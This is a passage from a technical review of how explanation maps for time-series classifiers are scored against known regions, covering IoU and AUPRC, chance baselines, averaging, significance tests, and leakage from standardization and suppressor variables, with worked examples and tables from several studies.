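| Uniform | 0.634 | 0.688 | 0.637 | 0.379 | 0.588 |
| Occlusion, one step | 0.538 | 0.406 | 0.625 | 0.280 | 0.562 |
| Occlusion, six steps | 0.595 | 0.504 | 0.650 | 0.363 | 0.675 |
| Occlusion, six steps, with floor | 0.606 | 0.594 | 0.637 | 0.375 | 0.700 |
| Gradient | 0.563 | 0.512 | 0.613 | 0.269 | 0.487 |
| Gradient × input | 0.523 | 0.422 | 0.625 | 0.267 | 0.450 |

Each ECG score covers 80 cases: eight heartbeats for each of five diagnostic tasks, with two random seeds. On supplied ECG regions, the AUPRC ranges from 0.406 to 0.688 even though every region's credit is the same. The score rises as the occlusion profile becomes smoother.

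Faithfulness is constant by construction, as Menadjiev and colleagues point out, because their measure removes whole regions and depends only on the regions' totals, which no profile can change. A test that altered single steps might well show that the six maps differ in faithfulness at that level. The experiment does establish that two explanations can agree completely about which waves matter and still differ by 0.28 in AUPRC.

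That is a large difference for this field. In another of their ECG comparisons, eight competing methods had AUPRCs between 0.447 and 0.554, so changing the profile within one method moved the score by more than twice that range. GRAIL's best score with an earlier profile was 0.519, behind TimeSHAP at 0.554, but the new default put GRAIL in the lead. The runs used different numbers of heartbeats, but it is still hard to read the result as progress in finding the evidence.

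When Menadjiev and colleagues added a step that reorders the regions by importance, faithfulness fell from 0.620 to 0.561, but the AUPRC stayed at 0.606.

A small example shows why uniform credit scores so well on overlap. Suppose that steps 41 to 60 have a total credit of 10 and the other 80 steps share a credit of 1, or 0.0125 each. Uniform credit gives every step in the region 0.5, so all 20 rank first and the IoU is 1. A peaked profile might instead put 9.9 on steps 49 to 53 and divide the remaining 0.1 among the other 15 steps in the region, which then get 0.0067 each and rank below the background. The IoU falls to 5/35, or 0.14, and the AUPRC to 0.35. Relevance mass accuracy is 10/11, or 0.91, for both maps because it depends only on the totals.

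Supplied regions give the uniform profile a further advantage, because the map has exactly the same edges as the mask before anyone queries the classifier. Most of this advantage disappears when GRAIL has to find the regions itself. Suppose it credits steps 46 to 70 instead of 41 to 60. Uniform credit leaves 25 tied steps, of which 15 are right, so the matched cut averages an IoU of about 0.43 and the highest point falls in the known region 60 per cent of the time. A profile that gives more credit to steps 46 to 60, where the pattern is, scores 0.60 and always passes the pointing game.

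Peaked credit scores higher on precision because a high threshold leaves only the few steps around the peak, and these are usually inside the region. The ECG results follow this pattern, but some of the differences are tiny. With supplied regions, the best pointing score is 0.650, compared with 0.637 for the uniform profile, a difference of one case out of 80. With found regions, the scores are 0.700 and 0.588, a difference of nine cases.

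Because of this trade-off, the same method can look too wide on one benchmark and too narrow on another. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) presents example maps in which integrated gradients highlights unnecessarily large areas, while the paper's own learned mask stays on the peaks that make up the known region. On ECG strips, where the known regions were whole heartbeats, integrated gradients scored lower than Grad-CAM, whose maps were much broader.

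### Tolerance margins and range-based scores

One way to forgive small boundary errors is to add a tolerance margin. With a margin of five steps, a highlighted step counts as correct if it lies within five steps of the known region, and a region step counts as found if any highlighted step lies within five steps of it. A 20-step block that starts five steps late then has perfect precision and recall.

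Unfortunately, so does a map that highlights only steps 46 and 57. Both are in the region, and every step from 41 to 60 is within five steps of one of them. The ordinary IoU of this map is 0.10. A margin also enlarges the target, from 20 steps to 30 in this case and from 4 to 14 for a short spike. On ECGs, the margin can include a neighbouring wave with a different meaning.

Researchers in anomaly detection, which looks for unusual stretches in a series, have dealt with this problem for longer. One common adjustment counts a whole region as found if the program flags any step in it. In the 100-step example, 20 random steps include at least one from the region 99 per cent of the time, so a random map averages an adjusted recall of 0.99.

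Tatbul, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Precision and Recall for Time Series*, propose scores for whole ranges instead of points. Their recall for one known region is

α × E + (1 − α) × C × S

E is 1 if the prediction overlaps the region and 0 otherwise. S is the share of the region that the prediction covers, and users can give more weight to the start, middle or end. C is 1 if at most one unbroken run overlaps the region, and lower if several do, typically one divided by their number. The weight α sets how much credit a prediction gets for any overlap, however small. The overall recall is the average over regions. Precision is calculated in the same way for each predicted run, but without E.

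Extra weight on the middle makes sense for the Gaussian pulse because most of the evidence is there. If a map highlights the central 8 steps of a 20-step window, its recall is 0.40 with equal weights and 0.62 with the middle weighting that Tatbul and colleagues suggest. The penalty for fragments is also useful because it distinguishes a solid block from scattered points, which ordinary IoU cannot do.

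The drawback is that the score depends on the settings. If a map highlights steps 44 to 48 and 55 to 59, its recall is 0.50 with α = 0 and no penalty for fragments. Adding the usual penalty lowers it to 0.25, and also raising α to 0.5 brings it to 0.63. Tatbul and colleagues show the same sensitivity with artificial predictions that cover only the front of each anomaly. Their F1 score is 0.42 when the weighting favours the front and 0.11 when it favours the back. Their method is meant to be flexible, but this lets anyone comparing explanations choose several settings after seeing the results.

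Range-based precision is a particular problem for attribution maps because it gives every run of highlighted steps the same weight, whatever its length. If a map highlights all of a 20-step region and three isolated steps outside it, ordinary precision is 20/23, or 0.87, but range-based precision is 1/4. Maps thresholded by rank often have stray steps like these, so the score would mostly reflect the amount of noise.

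*Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (Wagner, Nair and colleagues, 2025) checked 37 measures against nine properties that a good measure should have, such as preferring a prediction with fewer false alarms. None of the measures, including the range-based and tolerant ones, satisfied all nine. The ordinary F1 score satisfied three, and IoU must satisfy the same three because it always ranks predictions in the same order.

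This is weaker evidence against IoU than it sounds. Several of the properties concern alarms that somebody has to act on, so they reward early detection and penalise repeated warnings, but a person who reads an attribution map after the prediction has no reason to prefer the start of the pattern. Some failures are also edge cases. For instance, F1 doesn't fall when a prediction that has missed everything gets another wrong step, because it is already zero.

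Wagner and colleagues point out that the proper size of a margin depends on the errors in the labels, which the data alone do not reveal. They would rather settle doubts about labels when building the dataset. The exact location of a planted pattern is known, so a margin has no labelling error to correct, and a narrower mask is a better way to handle a pulse that fades. For expert marks, the margin should be based on measured disagreement. On the ECG leads mentioned above, that would justify a margin of about two steps for the ends of a T wave and less than one for the start of a QRS complex.

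## Chance levels, averages and comparisons between methods

A map that contains no information about the known region still overlaps it by chance. The amount of overlap depends on the size of the region, the number of highlighted steps and whether those steps are adjacent or scattered. The same IoU can therefore be a good result on one dataset and worse than guessing on another.

### What scattered points score

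Suppose a program highlights 20 random steps in the 100-step example. Each step has a 20 per cent chance of lying in the known region, so the program finds 20 × 0.2 = 4 region steps on average. Four hits give an IoU of 4/36, or 0.111. The average IoU is slightly higher, 0.113, because one hit more than four raises the score by more than one hit fewer lowers it.

There is a general formula for maps that highlight each step independently. If the region occupies a share p of the series and the map highlights a share q, then

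expected IoU = pq / (p + q − pq)

*Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* proves this for any two independent random sets. With a matched cut, q equals p and the formula reduces to p/(2 − p). *From slides (through tiles) to pixels* (2023), a paper on explaining pathology-slide models, derives the same value for two maps of random numbers between 0 and 1. Cutting both maps at a threshold t highlights a share 1 − t of each, and their IoU is (1 − t)/(1 + t). At t = 0.8 this is again 0.111.

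The chance level also rises with the number of highlighted steps, so it is higher for a paper that uses a looser cutoff. In the 100-step example, it is 0.15 for 40 random steps and 0.20 for all 100.

Individual maps vary around these averages. About 2 per cent of random maps with 20 highlighted steps have eight or more of them inside the region, which gives an IoU of at least 0.25.

### Why blocks need their own baseline

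Now suppose the 20 highlighted steps form one unbroken block at a random position. The block can start at 81 places. In 42 of them it misses steps 41 to 60, and in the other 39 it overlaps them by 1 to 20 steps. The average IoU is 0.19, well above the 0.11 for scattered points.

Part of the increase comes from the region's position, since random blocks cover the middle of the series more often than the ends and contain 4.9 region steps on average instead of 4. The rest arises because IoU rises faster than proportionally with overlap, so a few near-perfect overlaps outweigh many misses. If the block could wrap round from the end of the series to the start, it would contain exactly 4 region steps on average, but its average IoU would still be 0.155.

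| Length of a region in the middle of 100 steps | Average IoU, scattered points | Average IoU, random block |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.041 |
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.085 |
| 20 | 0.113 | 0.191 |
| 40 | 0.252 | 0.487 |

With a 40-step region, a randomly placed block averages almost 0.5, which some evaluations treat as the mark of a correct explanation.

Explainers that score whole segments, and methods with smooth maps such as Grad-CAM, highlight blocks even when their attributions are meaningless. Comparing them with randomly scattered points therefore gives them credit for the shape of their highlights. The advantage is larger still when the explainer is given the true boundaries. In an ECG example from Menadjiev and colleagues, a heartbeat is divided into three waves and six stretches of background. A method that spreads attribution evenly within each region but ranks the nine regions at random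 puts the right wave first one time in nine. Its IoU is then 1, so its average is at least 0.11. If that wave fills a tenth of the beat, randomly scattered points average only about 0.05.

A fair baseline keeps the shape of the explanation map and randomises only its position. Brain researchers need a similar baseline because neighbouring parts of the brain tend to have similar values, which inflates statistics that treat them as independent. *Five energy metabolism pathways show distinct regional distributions and lifespan trajectories* uses "spin tests", which rotate a brain map to new positions while preserving its spatial pattern.

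A program can slide the attribution map along the time series, wrapping the end round to the start, and compute the IoU at every shift. This requires no further runs of the classifier. If a map highlights steps 46 to 65, for example, its IoU is 0.60, and 11 of the 100 shifts score at least as high. One such map is weak evidence that the method can find the region, but the same result on 50 series would be convincing. For a segment-based explainer, shuffling the credits among its segments gives a similar baseline.

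### Correcting for chance

To put scores on a common scale, researchers can subtract the chance level and divide by the room that remains above it:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

After correction for chance, a chance-level map scores 0 and a perfect map scores 1. The IoU of 0.33 in the 100-step example becomes 0.25 if the baseline uses scattered points and 0.18 if it uses a random block. On the ECG strips of Suh and colleagues, where random values scored 0.109, the corrected scores are 0.42 for Grad-CAM and 0.01 for KernelSHAP.

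Baer and colleagues rescale AUPRC this way, with the prevalence as the chance level. In one of their datasets, the pattern is a straight rise that lasts 30 of 150 steps in one class and 60 in the other. For one network, the corrected AUPRC of integrated gradients is −0.018 in the first class and −0.024 in the second, so the maps are no better than random in either. The raw values must be about 0.19 and 0.39, which would make the method look twice as good at finding the longer pattern.

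For short series, the prevalence only approximates the chance level of AUPRC. If AUPRC is computed as the average precision at the ranks of the region steps, a random ranking of the 100-step series averages 0.23, not the prevalence of 0.20. Small positive corrected values may therefore also be due to chance.

Baer's xaitimesynth package can apply the correction to AUPRC and AUC-ROC. AUC-ROC is the probability that a random step inside the region ranks above a random step outside it, and its chance level is 0.5 regardless of the region's size. Map A from the earlier comparison scores 0.94, while Map B scores 0.44, slightly worse than chance, because half of the region is at the bottom of its ranking. The package also includes normalized attribution correspondence, a measure adapted from eye-tracking research. It rescales the map to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then averages the values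 inside the region, so a random map scores about 0 without correction.

Correcting for chance matters when comparing scores between datasets, or between methods whose maps have different shapes. It doesn't change the ranking of methods on one dataset if they all have the same baseline. The correction also makes very bad scores look mild. With a chance level of 0.11, the lowest possible IoU, 0, becomes only about −0.13.

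### Averages over series and classes

Most papers report one number per method and dataset. This number is commonly either the average of the IoUs of the individual series or the total intersection across all series divided by the total union.

Suppose a method finds 10 region steps in each of two series, at matched cuts, so that it marks as many steps as each region contains. The first region has 10 steps, so its IoU is 1. The second has 50, so the union is 90 steps and the IoU is 10/90, or 0.11. The mean IoU is 0.56. Pooling the two series gives an intersection of 20 steps and a union of 100, so the pooled IoU is 0.20. Pooling weights each series by the size of its union, so the second series counts nine times as much as the first.

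Wang, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*, criticise pooled IoU because it favours methods that do well on large objects. It has been the standard since 2008 in their field, where networks label every pixel of an image. However, when they trained 15 networks on 12 datasets, pooled and per-image scores ranked the networks in nearly the same order. The choice between them may matter more for attribution maps, because methods with broad maps tend to suit long regions and methods with narrow maps short ones.

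A paper should at least state how it averages IoU. *Echofilter* (2022), which describes a network for cleaning up sonar recordings, reports pooled IoU for two of its test sets and the mean over files for a third, and specifies which method applies to each. Readers who miss that sentence might well compare the figures directly.

Scores for individual series also show variation that an average hides. Wang and colleagues average only the lowest image scores to see how badly a network can fail. On one dataset, the networks' mean IoU ranged from 46 to 60 per cent, but all of them scored zero on the worst 1 per cent of images. An explanation method with an average IoU of 0.5 may likewise produce a fair map for every series, or excellent maps for some and useless ones for others, and a histogram of its scores would show which.

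An average over all series can also hide low scores in one class. If 90 series from one class have an IoU of 0.6 and 10 from another have 0.1, the overall mean is 0.55 and the mean of the two class averages is 0.35. This can happen even when classes are the same size, and Baer and colleagues found large differences between such classes. A table with one row per class takes little space and avoids having to choose how to weight the classes.

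Leaving out misclassified series is sensible when all the methods explain the same network, but it can distort a comparison between networks. If one network classifies 95 of 100 series correctly and another only 60, the second network's average score probably covers easier series. Scoring both networks on the series that both classified correctly would remove this advantage, and the paper should report how many series remain.

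### Seeds and paired tests

Retraining a network from a different random seed can change its attribution maps, so many papers repeat the experiment and report a spread after each score, but the "±" doesn't always mean the same thing. Xie and colleagues give the standard deviation over three seeds, while Menadjiev and colleagues give the standard error. With three seeds, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √3, which makes it 42 per cent smaller.

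Three runs also give a poor estimate of the true spread. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the reported value to about six times it. Explaining more series doesn't narrow this interval, because all the maps from one run depend on the same trained network.

When two methods explain the same series, comparing their scores series by series is much more sensitive than comparing averages. Suppose one method scores 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 on six series, and another scores 0.15, 0.31, 0.44, 0.55, 0.71 and 0.84. The first method is ahead on every series, by 0.04 to 0.06. The averages are 0.55 and 0.50, a gap that looks negligible next to the standard deviation of each method's scores, which is about 0.25.

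The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks these differences by size and checks whether the positive or the negative ones dominate. If the methods were equally good, six differences would all have the same sign with probability 2/64, or about 0.03. With three pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 2/8, or 0.25, so the test cannot find a significant difference between averages from three seeds.

Menadjiev and colleagues score every method on the same series and apply the Wilcoxon test to the differences. Their main comparison, of faithfulness, involves 144 tests, about seven of which would fall below the usual 0.05 threshold even if there were no real differences. They therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results. They call their smallest localization experiment, with 16 cases, directional only. The main weakness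 is that the tests for each dataset come from a single run, so they do not show whether the results would hold after retraining.

Significance tests of overlap scores are rarer. Xie and colleagues test the significance of their classification results but not of their explanation scores. Kim and Park use paired t-tests for their perturbation results but not for IoU.

### The AnchorMoE comparison

Xie and colleagues include a random map in their comparison, which makes the results much easier to interpret. The table gives scores on two of their four synthetic datasets. Localized-Context has one planted motif and a weak unmarked offset, and Distractor has two motifs and a strong irrelevant pattern. IoU uses the matched cut, counted in patches.

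| Method | Localized-Context: AUPRC | Localized-Context: IoU | Distractor: AUPRC | Distractor: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.199 ± 0.009 | 0.122 ± 0.009 | 0.392 ± 0.018 | 0.250 ± 0.007 |
| Plain gradient | 0.148 ± 0.010 | 0.056 ± 0.006 | 0.512 ± 0.024 | 0.409 ± 0.020 |
| Gradient × input | 0.165 ± 0.015 | 0.093 ± 0.005 | 0.573 ± 0.022 | 0.461 ± 0.022 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.165 ± 0.015 | 0.093 ± 0.005 | 0.573 ± 0.022 | 0.461 ± 0.022 |
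| Integrated gradients | 0.256 ± 0.083 | 0.188 ± 0.094 | 0.734 ± 0.012 | 0.558 ± 0.029 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.241 ± 0.050 | 0.186 ± 0.076 | 0.676 ± 0.010 | 0.519 ± 0.018 |
| Dynamask | 0.207 ± 0.016 | 0.155 ± 0.042 | 0.469 ± 0.017 | 0.347 ± 0.014 |
| FIT | 0.353 ± 0.068 | 0.377 ± 0.072 | 0.578 ± 0.015 | 0.462 ± 0.038 |
| TimeX | 0.197 ± 0.024 | 0.159 ± 0.082 | 0.555 ± 0.010 | 0.481 ± 0.027 |
| AnchorMoE | 0.584 ± 0.015 | 0.434 ± 0.015 | 0.799 ± 0.018 | 0.580 ± 0.013 |

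(DeepLIFT, which compares a network's internal activity with that for a baseline input, has exactly the same scores as gradient × input on all four datasets, so the two rows count as one method in practice.)

The random baseline has a higher IoU than the motif's length would suggest. On Localized-Context, the motif fills 16 of 128 steps, so individual steps chosen at random would have an average IoU of 0.067. The reported value is 0.122 because the scores are calculated over patches. If each series had 16 patches and the motif touched three of them, random choices would average a precision of 0.19 and an IoU of 0.12, which matches the reported figures. Chance levels therefore have to be calculated over the same units as the scores.

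Plain gradients score 0.056 on Localized-Context, less than half the chance level given in the random row. Without that row, they would seem to locate the motif weakly. The gap of 0.066 from chance is several times the spread, so noise cannot explain it. The gradient maps must systematically rank the motif's patches low, and inverting them would probably give a score above chance. One possible cause is that the class score has already levelled off with respect to the motif, which makes the gradient there small.

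TimeX, an explainer that trains a second model to imitate the classifier, scores just below random on AUPRC (0.197 against 0.199) and above it on IoU (0.159 against 0.122). Both gaps are smaller than the spread in TimeX's own scores, so neither gap is evidence that TimeX differs from random on this dataset. The same is true of the IoU scores for integrated gradients, DeepSHAP and Dynamask.

On Distractor, TimeX scores higher on IoU and FIT scores higher on AUPRC. FIT's lead, unlike TimeX's, is larger than either method's spread, but it is only about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence from three seeds.

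AnchorMoE has the highest scores on all four datasets, but its lead is much clearer on AUPRC than on IoU.

| Dataset | Runner-up | AnchorMoE's lead on AUPRC | Runner-up's spread | AnchorMoE's lead on IoU | Runner-up's spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localized-Context | FIT | 0.231 | 0.068 | 0.057 | 0.072 |
| Composition-Context | FIT | 0.133 | 0.009 | 0.041 | 0.015 |
| Distractor | Integrated gradients | 0.065 | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
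| Multi-Distractor | Integrated gradients | 0.089 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.024 |

AnchorMoE's lead over the runner-up is larger than the runner-up's spread in every AUPRC comparison, but in only one of the four IoU comparisons. The other three IoU leads could still be real if AnchorMoE was ahead in each of the three runs, but the paper doesn't report the differences for each run.

AUPRC and IoU may also be averaged over series differently. With 16 patches per series, a random ranking should have an AUPRC of about 0.32 on Localized-Context when averaged over series, far above the reported 0.199. That figure would make sense if Xie and colleagues pooled the patches of all series into one ranking. In that case, a method would also get a higher AUPRC for keeping its values on the same scale across series, which doesn't affect a per-series IoU.

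The random row also makes comparisons between datasets possible. FIT's IoU on Localized-Context (0.377) is close to Dynamask's on Distractor (0.347), but after correction for chance the scores are 0.29 and 0.13. The gap widens because Distractor has two motifs, so random explanations score higher on it.

### The GroupSegment-SHAP comparison

Kim and Park's comparison has no random baseline. GroupSegment-SHAP has a higher average IoU over cells than SequenceSHAP (0.403 versus 0.324) and leads in all three settings, by 0.089 with one relevant block, 0.047 with two and 0.101 with distractors.

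Chance is unlikely to explain the two highest scores. Assuming 20 equal blocks of 60 cells and a cut that selects as many cells as are relevant, picking individual cells at random would average 0.03 when one block is relevant. Picking a whole block at random would be right one time in 20 and average 0.05. With two relevant blocks, these averages rise to 0.05 and 0.07. The lack of a row for chance matters more for the other four methods, which score between 0.077 and 0.093 with two relevant blocks. Those scores could be slightly better than chance or no better, depending on the cut, which the paper does not specify.

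A score can also be low because the method's maximum possible score is low. A method that scores whole time steps, such as TimeSHAP, cannot exceed 0.14 with a matched cut and one relevant block. Under those conditions, TimeSHAP's 0.073 in this setting would be about 40 per cent of the way from chance to its maximum. If the cut was wider, both the chance level and the maximum would be different.

Chance could also affect the gap between the top two methods, because they assign credit to different units. GroupSegment-SHAP's blocks fit the known region, so even random credits would sometimes produce a perfect score. Shuffling each method's credits among its own units, with the same cut, would show how much of the 0.079 gap comes from the units and how much from the credits. The comparison also has no spreads or significance tests. The closest available figure is the spread of 0.053 that Kim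 and Park report for the standard version of their method in a separate experiment with changing groups of variables. The gap is larger than that, but the data are different, so the size of the lead remains uncertain.

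## Whether the classifier uses the marked region

An overlap score is evidence about a map's faithfulness only if the classifier uses the known region. For planted patterns, the usual argument has five steps:

1. Only the known region carries information about the class.
2. The classifier predicts the class accurately.
3. The classifier therefore uses the region.
4. It uses all of the region and nothing outside it.
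5. A faithful map therefore gives its highest values to the region.

Baer and colleagues describe the third step only as likely. The fourth often goes unstated, but IoU depends on it, since a map's score drops for every time step in the region that it ranks too low. They acknowledge this assumption as a limitation of their study, noting that a model may legitimately rely on a few informative moments, such as the point where a level changes.

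### What high accuracy shows

The first three steps are fairly sound. If the rest of the series is unrelated to the class, a classifier that ignores the region can only guess, so a classifier that scores above chance must use the region in at least some series.

A two-class classifier may recognise the pattern in some series and guess in the rest. If such a classifier is 99 per cent accurate, only about 1 per cent of its correct predictions are lucky guesses. The least accurate network in the experiments of Baer and colleagues was right 72 per cent of the time. On the same assumption, 38 per cent of its correct predictions would be lucky guesses, and keeping only the correct predictions would not remove them.

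High accuracy is much weaker evidence for the fourth step. Suppose steps 41 to 60 of the 100-step series are raised by 1 in one class and lowered by 1 in the other, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that averages five of those steps is right 98.7 per cent of the time. With ten steps it is right 99.9 per cent of the time, so using the other ten would hardly help. A given accuracy requires the classifier to use some minimum share of the region, but on an easy task that minimum is low.

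The results of Baer and colleagues fit this. They trained two types of network on each of eight datasets, which gives 16 networks. If we average each network's chance-corrected AUPRC over their three attribution methods and two classes, the network with 72 per cent accuracy has the highest average, 0.53, and a network that classified every test series correctly has the lowest, −0.01. A network that can barely solve its task probably needs all the available evidence, but difficulty is not the only possible reason for the gap, because the datasets also contain different patterns.

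The same problem occurs with graphs (sets of nodes joined by links). One common benchmark adds a "house", a square with a triangle on top, to a graph and treats the whole house as the correct explanation. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that the square or the triangle alone also leads to the correct prediction in nearly all cases. The paper proposes using the smallest motif that is enough for a particular trained network to predict correctly as the known answer.

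On a time series, this would mean finding the shortest part of the pattern that the classifier needs. That would improve on marking the whole window, although the answer may not be unique. If any five of the 20 steps are enough, many sets of steps are equally good, and calling one of them correct would be arbitrary.

### Class information outside the region

The first step of the argument fails outright in Localized-Context and Composition-Context, the two datasets where Xie and colleagues left a class-dependent offset unmarked. Some evidence suggests that their classifiers used it. Composition-Context and Distractor both have two planted motifs per series, but Distractor has a strong irrelevant pattern instead of the offset. That pattern should make the motifs harder to find, yet plain gradients score well above chance on Distractor and below chance on Composition-Context. Scores are also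 below chance on the single-motif dataset with the offset and above chance on the dataset with three distractors. Classifiers that rely partly on the offset would produce these results. Xie and colleagues do not report a test that would confirm this, such as measuring accuracy after removing the offset.

Standardizing each series separately can also leak class information into the background, as the earlier example of a pulse and an oscillation showed. The same happens when the classes differ only in the length of a pattern. Take a series of 150 steps with noise of standard deviation 1, and raise the level by 2 over a share p of the steps. The mean of the series is then 2p, and its variance is 1 + 4p(1 − p). Standardizing therefore moves the background average from 0 to

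−2p / √(1 + 4p(1 − p))

Suppose that the raised part lasts 30 steps in one class and 60 in the other.

| | 30 raised steps (p = 0.2) | 60 raised steps (p = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean before standardizing | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Standard deviation before standardizing | 1.28 | 1.40 |
| Background average afterwards | −0.31 | −0.57 |
| Region average afterwards | 1.25 | 0.86 |

The class can now be predicted from the background. A classifier that only compared the average of 45 consecutive background steps from each series with a suitable threshold would be right about 93 per cent of the time.

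These are the settings of Baer and colleagues' Length-Level dataset. Both networks classify every test series correctly, but for the class with 60 raised steps, the average overlap is close to that of a random map. Five of the six combinations of network and attribution method score below chance, and the sixth, plain gradients on one network, scores 0.48.

Occlusion has the lowest corrected AUPRC, at −0.18. With 60 region steps out of 150, a map that ranked the whole region last would score about −0.27. The occlusion map is about two thirds of the way from chance to this worst possible ranking, so it must systematically rank the background above the region. A network that used the background level could produce this ranking.

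This explanation is an inference that depends on how Baer and colleagues standardized their data. They write that all instances undergo standardization, and that replacing a value with zero amounts to replacing it with the sample mean. Both remarks suggest, but do not establish, that they standardized each series separately. Their own explanation is that attribution methods focus on the points where the level changes. Such points lie at the edges of the region, which would explain scores near chance but less easily explain scores far below chance.

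The Amplitude-Level dataset also provides evidence against the standardization account. Its raised part always lasts 60 steps and has a height of 1 or 2. Standardizing each series would put the background averages at −0.36 and −0.57, nearly as far apart as in Length-Level. Yet the average corrected AUPRC for the class with the larger shift is 0.24, so a leak of this size doesn't always ruin the overlap. Repeating the Length-Level experiment with one mean and one standard deviation for the whole dataset would take little effort and would probably settle the question.

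The simplest precaution is to leave generated series unstandardized, or to standardize them all with the same two constants. The xaitimesynth documentation page *Datasets* describes a ready-made generator for the Cylinder-Bell-Funnel benchmark, whose three classes differ only inside a randomly placed window. The generator does not normalize the series by default. A user who then standardizes each series separately could reintroduce the leak, because a plateau raises the mean more than a ramp of the same height and length.

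### Background that helps without revealing the class

A classifier can make use of the background even when the background alone doesn't help predict the class. Suppose the label z is 1 or −1, and e is random interference with a standard deviation of 2, unrelated to z. One sensor records x₁ = z + e and another records x₂ = e. The sign of x₁ gives the right class 69 per cent of the time, while x₂ alone is useless. But x₁ − x₂ equals z, so a classifier that subtracts x₂ from x₁ is always right.

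Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because it cancels irrelevant variation in x₁. The best classifier gives both sensors equal weight with opposite signs. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are two channels of a time series over steps 41 to 60. The known region is then the 20 cells of the first channel that contain the class pattern. A map of absolute gradients gives equal values to 40 cells, 20 in each channel. With a matched cut of 20 cells and ties broken at random, the map's IoU averages about 0.34, even though it describes the classifier exactly.

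Training a second classifier on the background alone would not reveal this problem, because that classifier would do no better than guessing and the dataset would appear sound. The first step of the argument therefore requires a stronger condition, that the background gives no information about the class even when the classifier also has access to the region.

Independent noise meets this condition if the pattern sits at a known position and has a fixed length. Some of the other backgrounds in Baer's package do not, such as a random walk, where each value is the previous one plus a random step. If the pattern is a small bump at steps 41 to 60, the values at steps 40 and 61 show roughly where the background would have been without it. A good classifier should compare the bump with its surroundings, and a faithful map should then highlight some steps outside the mask.

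Haufe and colleagues drew attention to suppressors in brain imaging in 2014, and Wilming and colleagues later examined how attribution methods treat them. They were concerned that people would mistake a highlighted suppressor for a sign of the class. That is a good objection to showing such a map to a doctor without comment. But if faithfulness means showing what the model used, a faithful map has to include the suppressor.

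### Classes that differ in length or by an absence

In Length-Level, the two classes have the same raised level and differ only in how long it lasts, so no single raised step shows which class a series belongs to. The low steps just beyond the end of a short region are also evidence, even without standardization, because they show that the raised part has stopped. A step chosen at random lies in the background with probability 0.8 in the short class and 0.6 in the long one, so each background step slightly favours the short class. A mask that covers only the raised part leaves out this background evidence.

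A classifier can also treat one class as the default. Suppose one class contains a pulse and the other an oscillation. A network can learn to detect oscillations and predict "pulse" whenever it finds none. Removing the pulse from a series would then not change the prediction. A map that highlighted exactly the pulse would have an IoU of 1, even though the network does not use the pulse.

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) raised this problem for graph networks in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. According to the summary in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a network can rely on its bias terms, which are constants added regardless of the input, instead of one of two planted motifs. No explainer can then find that motif in the network's computation, because the network does not use it. Faber and colleagues also warned that a good explainer can look bad if the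 network is poorly trained or its architecture uses the rest of the graph. They still recommended synthetic data and built three benchmarks meant to avoid these faults.

A default class might also help explain why overlap scores differ so much between classes. In seven of Baer and colleagues' eight datasets, the class with the larger or longer pattern has the higher AUPRC. For one network on sine waves of different heights, occlusion scores 0.68 in the class with the tall wave and 0.31 in the class with the low one. This could happen because the network detects the tall wave and otherwise predicts the other class, or because the attribution method finds tall waves more easily, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

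### Age in an ECG classifier

For real recordings, researchers usually assume without checking that the classifier uses the marked region. Menadjiev and colleagues examined this directly with their network for left-ventricular hypertrophy, which receives the patient's age and sex along with the ECG. GRAIL can score age and sex alongside the waves of the heartbeat, where the QRS complex is the expected region.

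Attributions to age had an average size of 1.66, compared with 1.43 for the QRS complex and 0.24 for sex. Age outranked every region of the signal in 25 of the 40 cases. When Menadjiev and colleagues held age and sex fixed and scored only the signal, the QRS complex ranked first in 57.5 per cent of cases. That fell to 32.5 per cent when age and sex were included in the ranking.

The network had not changed, and GRAIL detected no change in how it used the signal. Among the signal regions alone, the QRS complex ranked first in 62.5 per cent of cases, slightly more often than before. The AUPRC over time steps was 0.473 both with and without age and sex in the comparison. An overlap score therefore did not show that the network relied heavily on age, because a map over time steps does not include age.

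The evidence for this reliance comes from an attribution method, so it needs some independent support. When Menadjiev and colleagues replaced each patient's age with a typical value and changed nothing else, the network's output changed by 1.15 on average, close to the average signed attribution of 1.27. They also ran GRAIL on synthetic series with three extra inputs whose roles they had chosen. The average attributions were 0.50 for a shortcut, 0.39 for a genuinely informative input and 0.06 for an irrelevant one. Only the last was indistinguishable from zero.

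Relying on age isn't necessarily a mistake, since doctors also read QRS voltage differently in older patients. But even setting age aside, the 57.5 per cent figure is a problem for the usual argument, because in more than four cases out of ten the largest attribution fell outside the region that cardiologists would mark.

### Scores that ignore the model

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object in principle to scoring explanations against known regions. They propose that a measure of explanation quality should satisfy "model relativism", which means that it should not always prefer the same explanation when the model changes. Scoring against a fixed mask for each input violates this. If the mask marks steps 41 to 60, a map that highlights exactly those steps has an IoU of 1 both for a network that uses the pattern there and for one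 that uses an offset at steps 1 to 20.

Their main demonstration uses a linear model with two inputs and weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Common measures score an explanation by how well its ranking and signs for the inputs match those of the weights. The scores stay the same if the weights become 0.99 and 0.01, where the second input barely matters, or 0.99 and 0.98, where both matter almost equally. IoU has the same weakness because it depends only on which time steps pass the cut.

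Rawal and colleagues instead measure how well the inputs that an explanation ranks highest predict the model's output. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to models that make identical predictions in different ways. Some of these models hide their use of a protected attribute, such as race or sex, from explanation methods. The measure detected this every time, but comparison with an ideal explanation did not.

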